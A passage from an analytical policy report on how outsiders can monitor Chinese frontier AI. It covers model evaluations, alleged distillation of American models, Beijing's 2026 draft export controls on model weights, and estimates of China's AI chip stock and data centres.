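Assessments also go out of date quickly. CAISI (2026) finished its work on GLM-5.2 on 8 July, three weeks after the model's release, and published it on 17 July. Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in August. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth in the Artificial Analysis ranking by mid-September, mostly because American companies had released new models. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model five days before Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro, so it could not have taken that model into account.

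An old assessment of an open-weight model can still be useful, because people can keep using the weights after the developer has replaced the model. But none of these tests covers models that Chinese developers have kept private, and the tests would miss more models if Beijing limited foreign access.

### Distillation

Tests measure what a model can do but don't show how its developer achieved it. This matters because Chinese developers may have trained some of their models on answers from American ones. Training a model on the outputs of another, often stronger, model is a standard technique called distillation. Developers openly use it to make small versions of their own large models, but using it on a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

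Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic said early in 2026 that Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had distilled their models on a large scale. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, repeated the charge in a memo, blaming foreign entities "principally based in China" (WYSU, 2026). He argued that distillation lets them release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

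On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. It also listed the American models that each company had targeted (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports that the companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of interactions since at least late 2024, and that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as saying that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

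Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports allegations that DeepSeek used American models to help train V3 and R1, and that Moonshot used them to improve Kimi's programming and mathematics. By mid-2026 Zhipu had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to teach its models to reason step by step. The companies are said to have bought access through intermediaries called "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from, and to have spread their requests across large pools of accounts. The advisory also disputes DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

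The main evidence for such claims is in the American companies' records, which outsiders can't examine. The companies can see accounts that run without a pause, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once, and groups of accounts that behave as if one person controlled them. These records show only that somebody collected the answers, not how much the answers improved a particular Chinese model.

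The figure of "billions of tokens" also doesn't settle whether distillation is a useful shortcut or the main source of a model's reasoning ability. Even ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3. But a developer would use another model's answers mainly in the later stages of training, where a small number of good examples can greatly change a model's behaviour.

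A bank worried about cyberattacks has no reason to care whether Zhipu's engineers discovered a technique or copied it from Anthropic's model, but the difference matters a great deal to a government trying to predict how Chinese developers would fare without access to American models. If Chinese developers depend on distillation, their lag behind American developers partly reflects the time it takes to collect answers, train on them and release the result, and it would grow if American companies shut them out. Otherwise, the lag is a better guide to their own ability.

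Distillation could also help explain why Chinese models do better on some tests than others. The Decoder suggests it as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results in exploit development. American companies train their public models to refuse many requests for help with cyberattacks, so a developer that trained on those models' outputs would get fewer good examples of that work. But the same pattern would appear if Moonshot had put less effort into cybersecurity, so test scores alone aren't enough to show that distillation was the cause.

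GLM-5.3's performance is hard to explain by copying alone. It built working attacks about as often as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected users. Zhipu is said to have taken data from the public American models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but these had scored much lower than Mythos Preview on the same benchmark in July. Zhipu may also have obtained answers from a stronger model that the advisory's description does not mention. If it did not, its own engineers must have added a good deal to what they copied.

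The countermeasures in the advisory could eventually provide better evidence of how much distillation matters. The agencies advise American companies to block suspicious accounts, send them to weaker models or quietly alter the answers they receive. If Chinese models kept improving at the same pace long after these measures took effect, distillation would look less important than the agencies claim. A slowdown would be harder to interpret, because a shortage of chips could also cause it.

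## Beijing's 2026 talks on limiting foreign access to Chinese models

British and American testers could download DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 because DeepSeek and Zhipu chose to publish the weights. In the summer of 2026, Chinese officials were talking with several large developers about whether foreigners should keep that kind of access.

### Why developers publish

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave his reasons in the interview that ChinaTalk translated in 2024. He thought that keeping a model closed protects a company only briefly, because competitors catch up, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and what they had learned. He also thought that DeepSeek lost little by publishing its work, and that publishing helped attract engineers, who enjoy seeing others build on what they have made.

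Publishing model weights also wins users abroad. A foreign business that does not want to send its data to a server in China can run downloaded weights on its own machines. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, adds that such users control their costs and can adapt the model to their own tasks. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that Chinese companies gave up revenue by publishing but gained trust, worldwide use and a recognised brand. Once several developers give their models away, a rival with a closed model of similar quality has trouble charging for it. This pressure led Baidu to publish model weights in 2025.

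The main argument that competition helps monitoring holds only if competition is what makes developers publish, if the published material contains the information monitors need, if the published models are close to the best that exist, and if the government allows all this to continue.

American developers compete just as hard as Chinese ones but mostly keep their strongest models closed, so competition can't fully explain why Chinese developers publish theirs. Chinese developers have also been behind, less trusted abroad and short of the chips to serve customers worldwide. A company in that position gains a lot by letting others run its models, more than a leading company would. Chinese developers might therefore publish less as they catch up, even if they compete as fiercely as before.

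Outsiders can learn little about a developer's resources or plans from published weights, and ChinaTalk points out that developers of open-weight models usually don't release their training data or training code.

### The July talks

Reuters reported the talks in early July, citing three unnamed people familiar with them. According to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), the story as carried by The Straits Times, the Ministry of Commerce had led meetings over the previous month with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Officials from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, also attended. None of the companies or agencies commented.

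The participants discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open-weight, including some unreleased ones. Only one of the three anonymous sources said officials had also discussed restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups and making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law.

The restrictions might apply only to future models, and it was unclear when or whether they would take effect. Reuters could not learn how they would work, but it found a possible indication in a journal of the Supreme People's Court, which described a May roundtable of Chinese legal experts. The experts proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools and a security review for more advanced ones. Under their proposal, developers would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models unpublished or restrict them to users in China.

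Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos, which they feared Washington might use against China. The US government had also set a precedent in June, when it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Fable and Mythos models. The News' *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* quotes Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks Beijing will have to accept that "some models will eventually become dangerous".

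If DeepSeek alone stopped publishing, it would lose users to Moonshot or Alibaba. A government rule that made all Chinese developers stop at the same time would remove the risk of losing users to a Chinese rival, although they could still lose users to open-weight models from other countries. Having ten frontier developers helps anyone monitoring Chinese AI if one company becomes secretive, but it helps little if the government restricts all ten.

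### The October draft

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Work on the draft began in the first half of the year, and officials consulted leading AI companies beforehand, according to a state media account summarised in 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*. The July talks were therefore probably part of that work. Two Beijing lawyers quoted in the account said the ministries had adopted several of the companies' suggestions.

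The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six AI items that the draft would prohibit and 17 that would need a licence. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the prohibited items include certain AI systems for generating malicious code and large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law.

The licence requirement matters most for monitoring, because it covers the core technology of the strongest general models, including their weights, source code and architecture. A model qualifies if it meets any one of three conditions:

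- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the top ten in the world in a major public evaluation.

No Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, puts the largest at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of that threshold. Four models exceeded two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. The ranking condition is the broadest, since it extends to safety, training efficiency and volume of use, and the draft does not name the rankings that count. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index in March, so it might have needed a licence then, despite having only about a trillion parameters.

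Press accounts differ on whether the restrictions apply only to models trained on "important data". Bloomberg's report, in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), describes the restricted models as trained on such data and either very large or highly ranked. ChinaTalk and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat size and rank as sufficient on their own. On their reading, the licence requirement covers Kimi K3 whatever data Moonshot used.

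In published answers to reporters (2026), reproduced by the Chinese technology site ITHome, the Commerce Ministry explained that what happens to a restricted model depends on how it reaches people abroad.

| How foreigners would get the model | Treatment in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Weights that are already public | No control |
| A new open-weight release | Licence, granted automatically |
| Installation in the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
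| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| The developer's app, website or paid programming interface | No control |
| A light version that runs on the user's own device | No control |

The draft is much milder than the July report suggested. Officials had discussed limits on closed models, but the draft lets foreigners use them through the developer's service. It even makes publishing restricted weights easier than selling them privately, because a developer needs an ordinary licence to give them to one foreign customer but automatically gets a licence to publish them. Once the weights are public, the controls no longer apply to them.

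Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn, however, that the automatic licences will depend on the final rules, and even an automatic licence gives the ministry an opportunity to refuse later. The prohibited items are a more immediate concern. If officials decided that a model as good at building attacks as GLM-5.3 counted as a system for generating malicious code, foreign testers could lose access to the kind of model they most want to examine.

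State media have defended the proposal. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) stresses that companies will still be able to export the vast majority of AI technologies freely. That is probably true, but most AI technologies are far from the frontier, and monitors care mainly about the few near it.

Under a rule that took effect at once, companies must register exports of the listed technologies with the Commerce Ministry beforehand until the final catalogue comes into force. They must report the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). An open release has no particular recipient or price, but the form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may be meant for open releases.

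Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for open release and overseas licensing. According to 联合早报's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*, MiniMax said its registration covered some recent and some forthcoming models. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) notes that the state media announcement did not identify any model versions or destination countries. These two cases show that registration need not delay a release for long, though companies the government was happy to publicise may not be typical.

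Registration also gives the Commerce Ministry information that foreign monitors will not see and that the internet regulator's filings were not designed to collect. To know whether a model is on the list, a company has to work out its training compute and parameter count. ChinaTalk believes Beijing is gathering data before deciding what to license.

The draft rule exempts published technology, which, as ChinaTalk notes, gives developers a reason to release very large models before the rule is final. Later they might keep their models just under the limit of two trillion parameters. Many models of 1.9 trillion parameters would therefore not be good evidence that Chinese developers had reached a technical ceiling.

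The consultation closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December. The proposals on leaks and start-up funding would need separate rules, because the catalogue lists only technologies.

### The Manus order

Beijing has been stricter about the sale of companies than about the publication of models. Manus, a start-up founded in China, makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. The company had moved to Singapore by December 2025, when Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. In April 2026, after a security review, the National Development and Reform Commission ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

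Reuters reported in July that the authorities had also investigated Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad, to see whether they had broken export control laws. In June the government tightened its rules on overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data. Under the October announcement, a company must now also register before control of a listed technology passes to a foreign owner, and it will need a licence for restricted technologies if the draft becomes law. ChinaTalk concludes that moving a company's legal home would not put it out of Beijing's reach.

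An open release gives outsiders one finished model, whereas a buyer like Meta also gets the unpublished code, the engineers and whatever they make next. Beijing therefore has a reason to block a $2 billion sale even while it lets developers release their weights for free. The Manus order is good evidence that Beijing wants to keep companies and their staff under Chinese control, but much weaker evidence that it wants to stop developers from publishing models.

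The order still makes monitoring somewhat harder. Foreign owners and investors can ask for accounts, plans and unreleased results that no outside researcher will see. If Beijing also restricted who may fund start-ups, fewer foreigners could ask for this information.

### What outsiders would lose

The final rules could turn out stricter than the draft, so it is worth considering what would happen if the releases stopped.

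Monitors would keep the weights they had already downloaded, but each month the newest public model would become less representative of Chinese capabilities. CAISI's scores imply that American models improve by roughly 33 points a month. If Chinese developers improved at that rate in private for a year, their models would gain about 400 points. The unreleased model would then succeed about 91% of the time on a task that the last public model solved half the time.

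Companies might stop publishing technical reports even if they kept releasing weights, because the draft counts architecture and training methods as core technology too. Outsiders could estimate the computing power used to train DeepSeek V3 and Xiaomi's models only because the companies had published the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Without those numbers, outsiders would have to guess the computing power from test scores.

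Through a paid service, testers could still put questions to the model and score the answers, which is much of what they do now. However, the developer would see the questions, which is a problem for tests that are supposed to stay secret, and could change the model at any time without telling anyone. Testers could no longer retrain the model to see what it does without its safeguards.

A service can also become unavailable suddenly. When the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using Fable and Mythos, the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A tester who relied on either model would have had to stop work. The government later lifted the controls on Fable.

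Public rankings such as the Artificial Analysis index would continue as long as the services stayed open, because their compilers do not need the weights. But the draft could make them less reliable. If placing in the top ten means applying for a licence, a developer has a reason to stay out of a ranking or submit a weaker model. It also has a reason to rank highly, because customers use the same rankings to choose what to buy.

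If Beijing closed the services to foreigners as well, the models would still be on sale to hundreds of millions of people in China. Foreign governments could probably reach them through Chinese accounts or intermediaries, much as Chinese companies are accused of reaching American models. Independent researchers would find that harder to do openly. They would still have job advertisements, court and company records, listed companies' accounts, the service register and any papers the developers still published. These sources help researchers find developers and estimate their resources, but they are poor evidence of what a model can do.

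### Models held back

In 2025 Michael Kuiken, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, said that China's best AI was probably "behind the curtain". If he is right, monitors who rely on published models will underestimate China's AI capabilities even while releases continue.

He is almost certainly right in a weak sense. Every developer finishes a model some time before releasing it, and MiniMax's October registration covered models that nobody outside had seen. Some developers also sell their best models without publishing the weights. In 2025 Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only as a service, and ByteDance published a 36-billion-parameter model while keeping its main Doubao models closed. Outsiders can still use and test these models, so they are not hidden in the way that would worry a government most.

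There is no public evidence for the stronger claim that China has models far better than any it sells, and holding such a model back would badly hurt its developer's business. Xiaomi led the Chinese developers for at most six weeks before Moonshot launched a higher-scoring model. A company that withheld a leading model for six months would probably have lost its lead by the time it released the model. Start-ups such as Zhipu, whose losses far exceed their revenue, can least afford that.

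Limiting access to a model hurts a developer that wants customers, but it matters much less if a state client pays for the model or the developer uses it internally to help build the next one. A commercial company can also hold back its most dangerous model and stay in the market, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview but kept selling other models. The July talks also covered unreleased models, which suggests that Chinese officials were at least considering the same approach.

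A hidden model would also need chips. At the efficiency DeepSeek reported for V3, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 84 million chip-hours. If DeepSeek really had 50,000 chips in early 2025, all as good as the H800, the run would have occupied all of them for 70 days. That is possible, but it would have left the company no chips for the models that made it famous. ByteDance could hide such a run more easily because it has far more money for chips and already keeps its best models closed.

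## Counting the computing power of Chinese developers

A developer that never releases a model still has to train it on chips. Frontier models need tens of thousands of them, according to Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* Outsiders can monitor the chip supply at several points. Five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's data on chip sales. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory in one device. These shipments leave traces in customs records, which Epoch has used to estimate where the chips end up, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Once installed, the chips need power and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

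Counting chips works best for large projects. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, equivalent to about 2.5% of the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. A monitor would be very unlikely to detect a training run that small by satellite.

### Four sources of computing power

Chinese developers use chips that China has imported legally, smuggled in or made itself, and they rent others in foreign data centres. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026, estimates the computing power from each of these four sources in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100.

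| Source | Central estimate | 90% range | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' published accounts |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Court cases and press investigations |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports and Epoch AI's data |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Tenders, press reports and an allowance for undiscovered deals |
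| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The top of the range is 1.4 times the bottom for legal imports, 2 times for Chinese chips, 3 times for rented capacity and 7 times for smuggled chips.

Analysts know most about legal imports because Nvidia and AMD are publicly traded. But measuring these imports in H100-equivalents understates how many users China's chips can serve. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. Yet the H20 has so much memory bandwidth that ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running trained models.

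ChinaTalk also left out pending orders for the H200, a stronger chip for which the US government has considered licence applications since January 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that buying three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028. An H200 is about as fast at arithmetic as an H100, so such a sale would more than double ChinaTalk's total. Such a sale may never happen. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that Chinese buyers have been avoiding American chips even where licences exist.

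Estimates of smuggling have risen with each attempt, partly because they cover longer periods. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000 of these. Epoch inferred the rest by assuming that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of the trade. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single criminal case.

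Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch treats the gap as consistent with large-scale smuggling, though countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

Huawei makes most of China's own AI chips. It accounts for 701,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's figure, and nine smaller makers supply the rest. Analysts agree closely on how many chips Huawei produces. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives 507,000 for 2024 and 805,000 for 2025, and Epoch gives 800,000 for 2025. For 2026 Epoch expects 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output.

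Epoch reached the 2026 figure by estimating how much memory Huawei could get, since it considers memory the main limit on production. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to a House committee in April, instead named the shortage of factories able to make advanced processors as the main limit. If he is right, a count based on memory could be too high. Epoch notes that its estimate matches a newspaper report of Huawei's plans, but this is weak confirmation because half of the 1.5 million comes from another press report of what Huawei planned to ship.

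It is also unclear how much useful work the Chinese chips do. Their H100-equivalent figures come from published specifications, but Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips fall further short of their rated speed. As of June 2025, RAND had counted fewer than ten models trained on Huawei hardware. Domestic chips passed 50% of the Chinese market in 2026, but Nvidia still dominates the training of frontier models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

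Rented capacity is the largest part of ChinaTalk's total and one of the hardest to check. Chinese companies can generally rent American chips legally in countries such as Malaysia. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would say. The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the possible range at 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is more than three times ChinaTalk's estimate for all four sources together.

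ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use much of this capacity for large training runs, because the data centres are too far away. This objection is weak because chips exchange data during training mostly with other chips in the same building, so the distance to engineers in Beijing hardly matters. Chinese rules on sending data abroad may be a bigger obstacle. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) mentions accusations that Moonshot trained partly on restricted American chips in third countries such as Thailand. The Chinese embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

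### How the errors combine

The ends of ChinaTalk's range for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million, are the sums of the lower and upper ends of the ranges for smuggling, rental, imports and domestic production. That would be right if the four errors always went in the same direction, so that whenever one quantity was at the top of its range, the other three were too. If the errors are independent, some will partly cancel out.

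A common approximation for independent errors is to take the distance from each central estimate to the end of its range, square the distances, add them and take the square root. In thousands of H100-equivalents, the distances to the upper ends are 110, 893, 196 and 774:

√(110² + 893² + 196² + 774²) ≈ 1,203

The distances to the lower ends are 65, 259, 344 and 426:

√(65² + 259² + 344² + 426²) ≈ 609

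The central estimates add up to 2.842 million, so the range becomes about 2.2 to 4.0 million. This range is two-fifths narrower than ChinaTalk's, although it uses no new information about any chip.

The true uncertainty probably lies between the two versions. Companies that can rent good chips abroad have less reason to smuggle them, so if analysts underestimate one, they may overestimate the other. But secrecy could lead them to underestimate both.

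The calculation also suggests that monitors should look next at smuggling and cloud computing. Perfect knowledge of legal imports would lower the upper end of the estimate by only about 5,000 H100-equivalents, while halving the uncertainty about smuggling would lower it by about 280,000. Better records from cloud providers would help nearly as much. American officials could require those records by law, as ChinaTalk recommends, without Beijing's cooperation.

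### Checks on the total

A second estimate, from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, starts from what the chips are used for. Chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other uses together require an estimated 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Dividing by 55%, to allow for chips that sit idle between requests, gives 431,000. Training adds 128,000, which brings the minimum to about 558,000. The final estimate is 2.8 million, on the assumption that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment.

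The two estimates were made separately and compared only when finished, and they match almost exactly. However, the match depends on the 20%, which came from conversations and other people's estimates. At 10% the answer would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The method may also count some idle chips twice, because both the 55% and the 20% allow for them. Adding the 237,000 and the 128,000 and dividing the total by 20%, without using the 55%, gives 1.8 million.

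A comparison with official figures is more reassuring. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. The total equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials meant 16-bit arithmetic, which is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million inside China, but only 800,000 if they meant 8-bit. Hart reports that the industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops by 2030, about six times as much, but outsiders would need to know the precision to check whether China had reached that target.

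Epoch's customs study estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power acquired worldwide since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million would be 9% of the 20 million that Epoch counts worldwide. The two estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk took much of its data on Nvidia and Huawei from Epoch. According to 何, China's share by number of chips is 18%, so the average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. A treaty that capped the number of chips would therefore affect China very differently from one that capped computing power.

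The most recent total is much higher. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on an American study, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The estimate puts China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October 2026, including about 1 million rented abroad, and forecasts 8.8 million in 2027, including 2.8 million rented.

If both this estimate and ChinaTalk's are right, the stock inside China doubled in less than a year, from 1.8 to 3.6 million H100-equivalents. The Chinese chip makers Huawei and Cambricon would account for only part of that increase. Epoch expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in the whole of 2026. Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000 chips, which would add about 130,000 at ChinaTalk's conversion rate. The remaining 800,000 or so would have to come from imports, smuggling or other Chinese makers,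 or reflect a difference in how the two organisations count.

Any count goes out of date quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales grew steadily at that rate, 60% of all the computing power ever sold would be less than a year old.

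### Data centres

China's AI data centres are numerous and mostly small by American standards. In 2023 the country had 633 large data centres of all kinds, 14 national supercomputing centres and 60 "intelligent computing" centres built for AI, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a paper from an Estonian think tank. These counts don't include the number of AI chips at each site.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows what a monitor can learn about one data centre from satellite images, company disclosures and local government announcements. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. Epoch judged that the first building was running in June 2025 because it was structurally complete and some fans on the cooling towers were blurred by movement. It judged that a second was running in May 2026, when cars were parked in front, and a third in August. Epoch estimates that the site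 now has 81,000 H100-equivalents and draws 170 megawatts. The site has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

China would need about 22 sites like Horinger to house ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 44 to house the larger stock implied by the Institute for Progress. The images also can't show who uses the chips. Huawei owns them but can rent them to any developer, and the cooling towers look the same whichever model is running.

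Datasets that include only confirmed sites miss most of China's capacity. *US vs China*, a website that reproduces Epoch's data on computing clusters, lists 110,000 H100-equivalents for China in March 2025 and 850,000 for the United States. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and its Chinese figures are rounded to one significant digit. Its total for China is 6% of ChinaTalk's estimate of the capacity inside the country nine months later. Even if China's capacity had doubled in those months, the dataset would have covered only about 12% of it in March 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats these Chinese numbers as lower bounds and left China out of its chart of planned clusters because too little was known about the country's plans.

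Some Chinese capacity is idle, though it is hard to say how much. Local governments wanted data centres for prestige and investment, but did not always have customers for them. MERICS reports that by 2024 the head of the National Data Administration was warning local officials against "blind and disorderly" construction. RAND found that China was allocating AI chips to companies inefficiently. At Horinger New Area, the development zone around Huawei's site, about 76% of the server racks are reportedly occupied. ChinaTalk assumes a much higher idle share, 70 to 90% of all China's chips at any given moment, but this includes chips in transit and machines waiting for their next training run.

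A monitor counting China's computing power can't simply leave out idle chips. They contribute nothing to Chinese AI today, but a developer could rent them and start a large training run without buying any chips, and outsiders tracking sales would see no change. Counting idle chips would help more with predicting what China could do in an emergency than with explaining what its developers are doing now.

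The central government wants to make use of scattered computing capacity. In 2021 the National Development and Reform Commission launched a national computing network to pool resources across public and private data centres. Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei lead one part of it, which combines different kinds of chips and distributes computing power like a public utility. The laboratory's director, Gao Wen, said of computing power, "Where it is does not matter," and compared it to electricity.

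*China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, published by Introl, a company that sells data-centre services, describes a network that China switched on in December 2025. The network connects 40 cities, and its operators claim it is 98% as efficient as a single data centre. That would be remarkable for training, since chips spend more time idle, waiting for data, as clusters grow, even inside one building. If the claim holds for large training runs, several modest centres could together do the work of one large enough to notice by satellite, and monitors could no longer assume that a training run takes place in one building.

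Pooling computing power would also create records, because whoever allocates it has to know which customers receive it and for how long. Beijing would therefore learn a great deal about its developers' resources from a working national network. Foreigners would benefit only if Beijing agreed to share those records.

### Who has the chips

A national total is little help in estimating any one developer's computing power. Epoch AI concludes that even worldwide, most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI. In ChinaTalk's demand-side analysis, training accounts for 128,000 H100-equivalents, less than 5% of the 2.8 million. The author assumed this was divided among five large developers, ten medium-sized ones, five state or military-linked organisations and some specialised uses. The division starts from the number of chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3, which the author raised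 by half because he or she suspected under-reporting.

How the chips are divided among developers matters for monitoring. If ten developers share the 128,000 chips equally, each has 12,800 and would need nine months at V3's efficiency to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Beijing's October draft. If one developer has half of the same national total, it can finish that run in 55 days and could complete six such runs in a year.

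One way researchers have tried to estimate a developer's computing power is from its electricity capacity. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, from which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* derives 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. This method works only if the developer publishes its power capacity and researchers have a good idea of which chips it runs.

Spending is a rougher guide. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance will together spend about $102 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $764 billion for five American companies. Epoch estimates that Horinger cost $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, $102 billion would buy 1.3 million H100-equivalents. It could buy more, because Nvidia chips are cheaper for the same computing power, or less,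 because some of the money will go on land, networks and buildings that are not yet finished. The figure also covers only four companies and doesn't separate spending on frontier models from spending on shopping and video apps.

Other researchers look at what developers publish about their models. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no indication of what hardware was used for at least 40% of top models. Among notable developers, only Zhipu documented training on Huawei's chips. Press reports have linked DeepSeek to the same chips, but its model documentation does not mention them. Some information about hardware appears only in Chinese-language announcements.

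Epoch AI tracks who owns chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, but not those from other Chinese makers, which supplied 23% of China's domestically produced computing power by ChinaTalk's figures. Two of the largest of these makers, T-Head and Kunlunxin, belong to Alibaba and Baidu, so the data probably understate the resources of two companies that a monitor would particularly want to measure.

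### Does scarcity concentrate development?

If chips are scarce, only the richest companies should be able to get enough of them, which would leave fewer developers to watch. Some evidence supports this. Chan told the House committee that start-ups suffer most from the shortage because they have less money as well as fewer chips. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, and no Chinese start-up has anything comparable.

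So far, the scarcity of computing power has limited what developers can do more than it has reduced their number. RAND found that even ByteDance and Baidu complained of having too little, and that companies were rationing it by running fewer and smaller projects at once. Ten developers still compete at or near the frontier. Meituan claims to have a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this claim is technically plausible. According to TechNode (2026), DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in its own data centre, to serve users, not to train models. Smaller companies can also rent capacity, use local subsidies for computing power, or reduce the computing power they need for training by distilling other models.

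Chips are far more plentiful in the United States than in China, but they are no more evenly distributed. Five American companies own an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Wealth may do more than scarcity to concentrate chips, but outsiders lack the reliable figures for each Chinese developer needed to settle the question.

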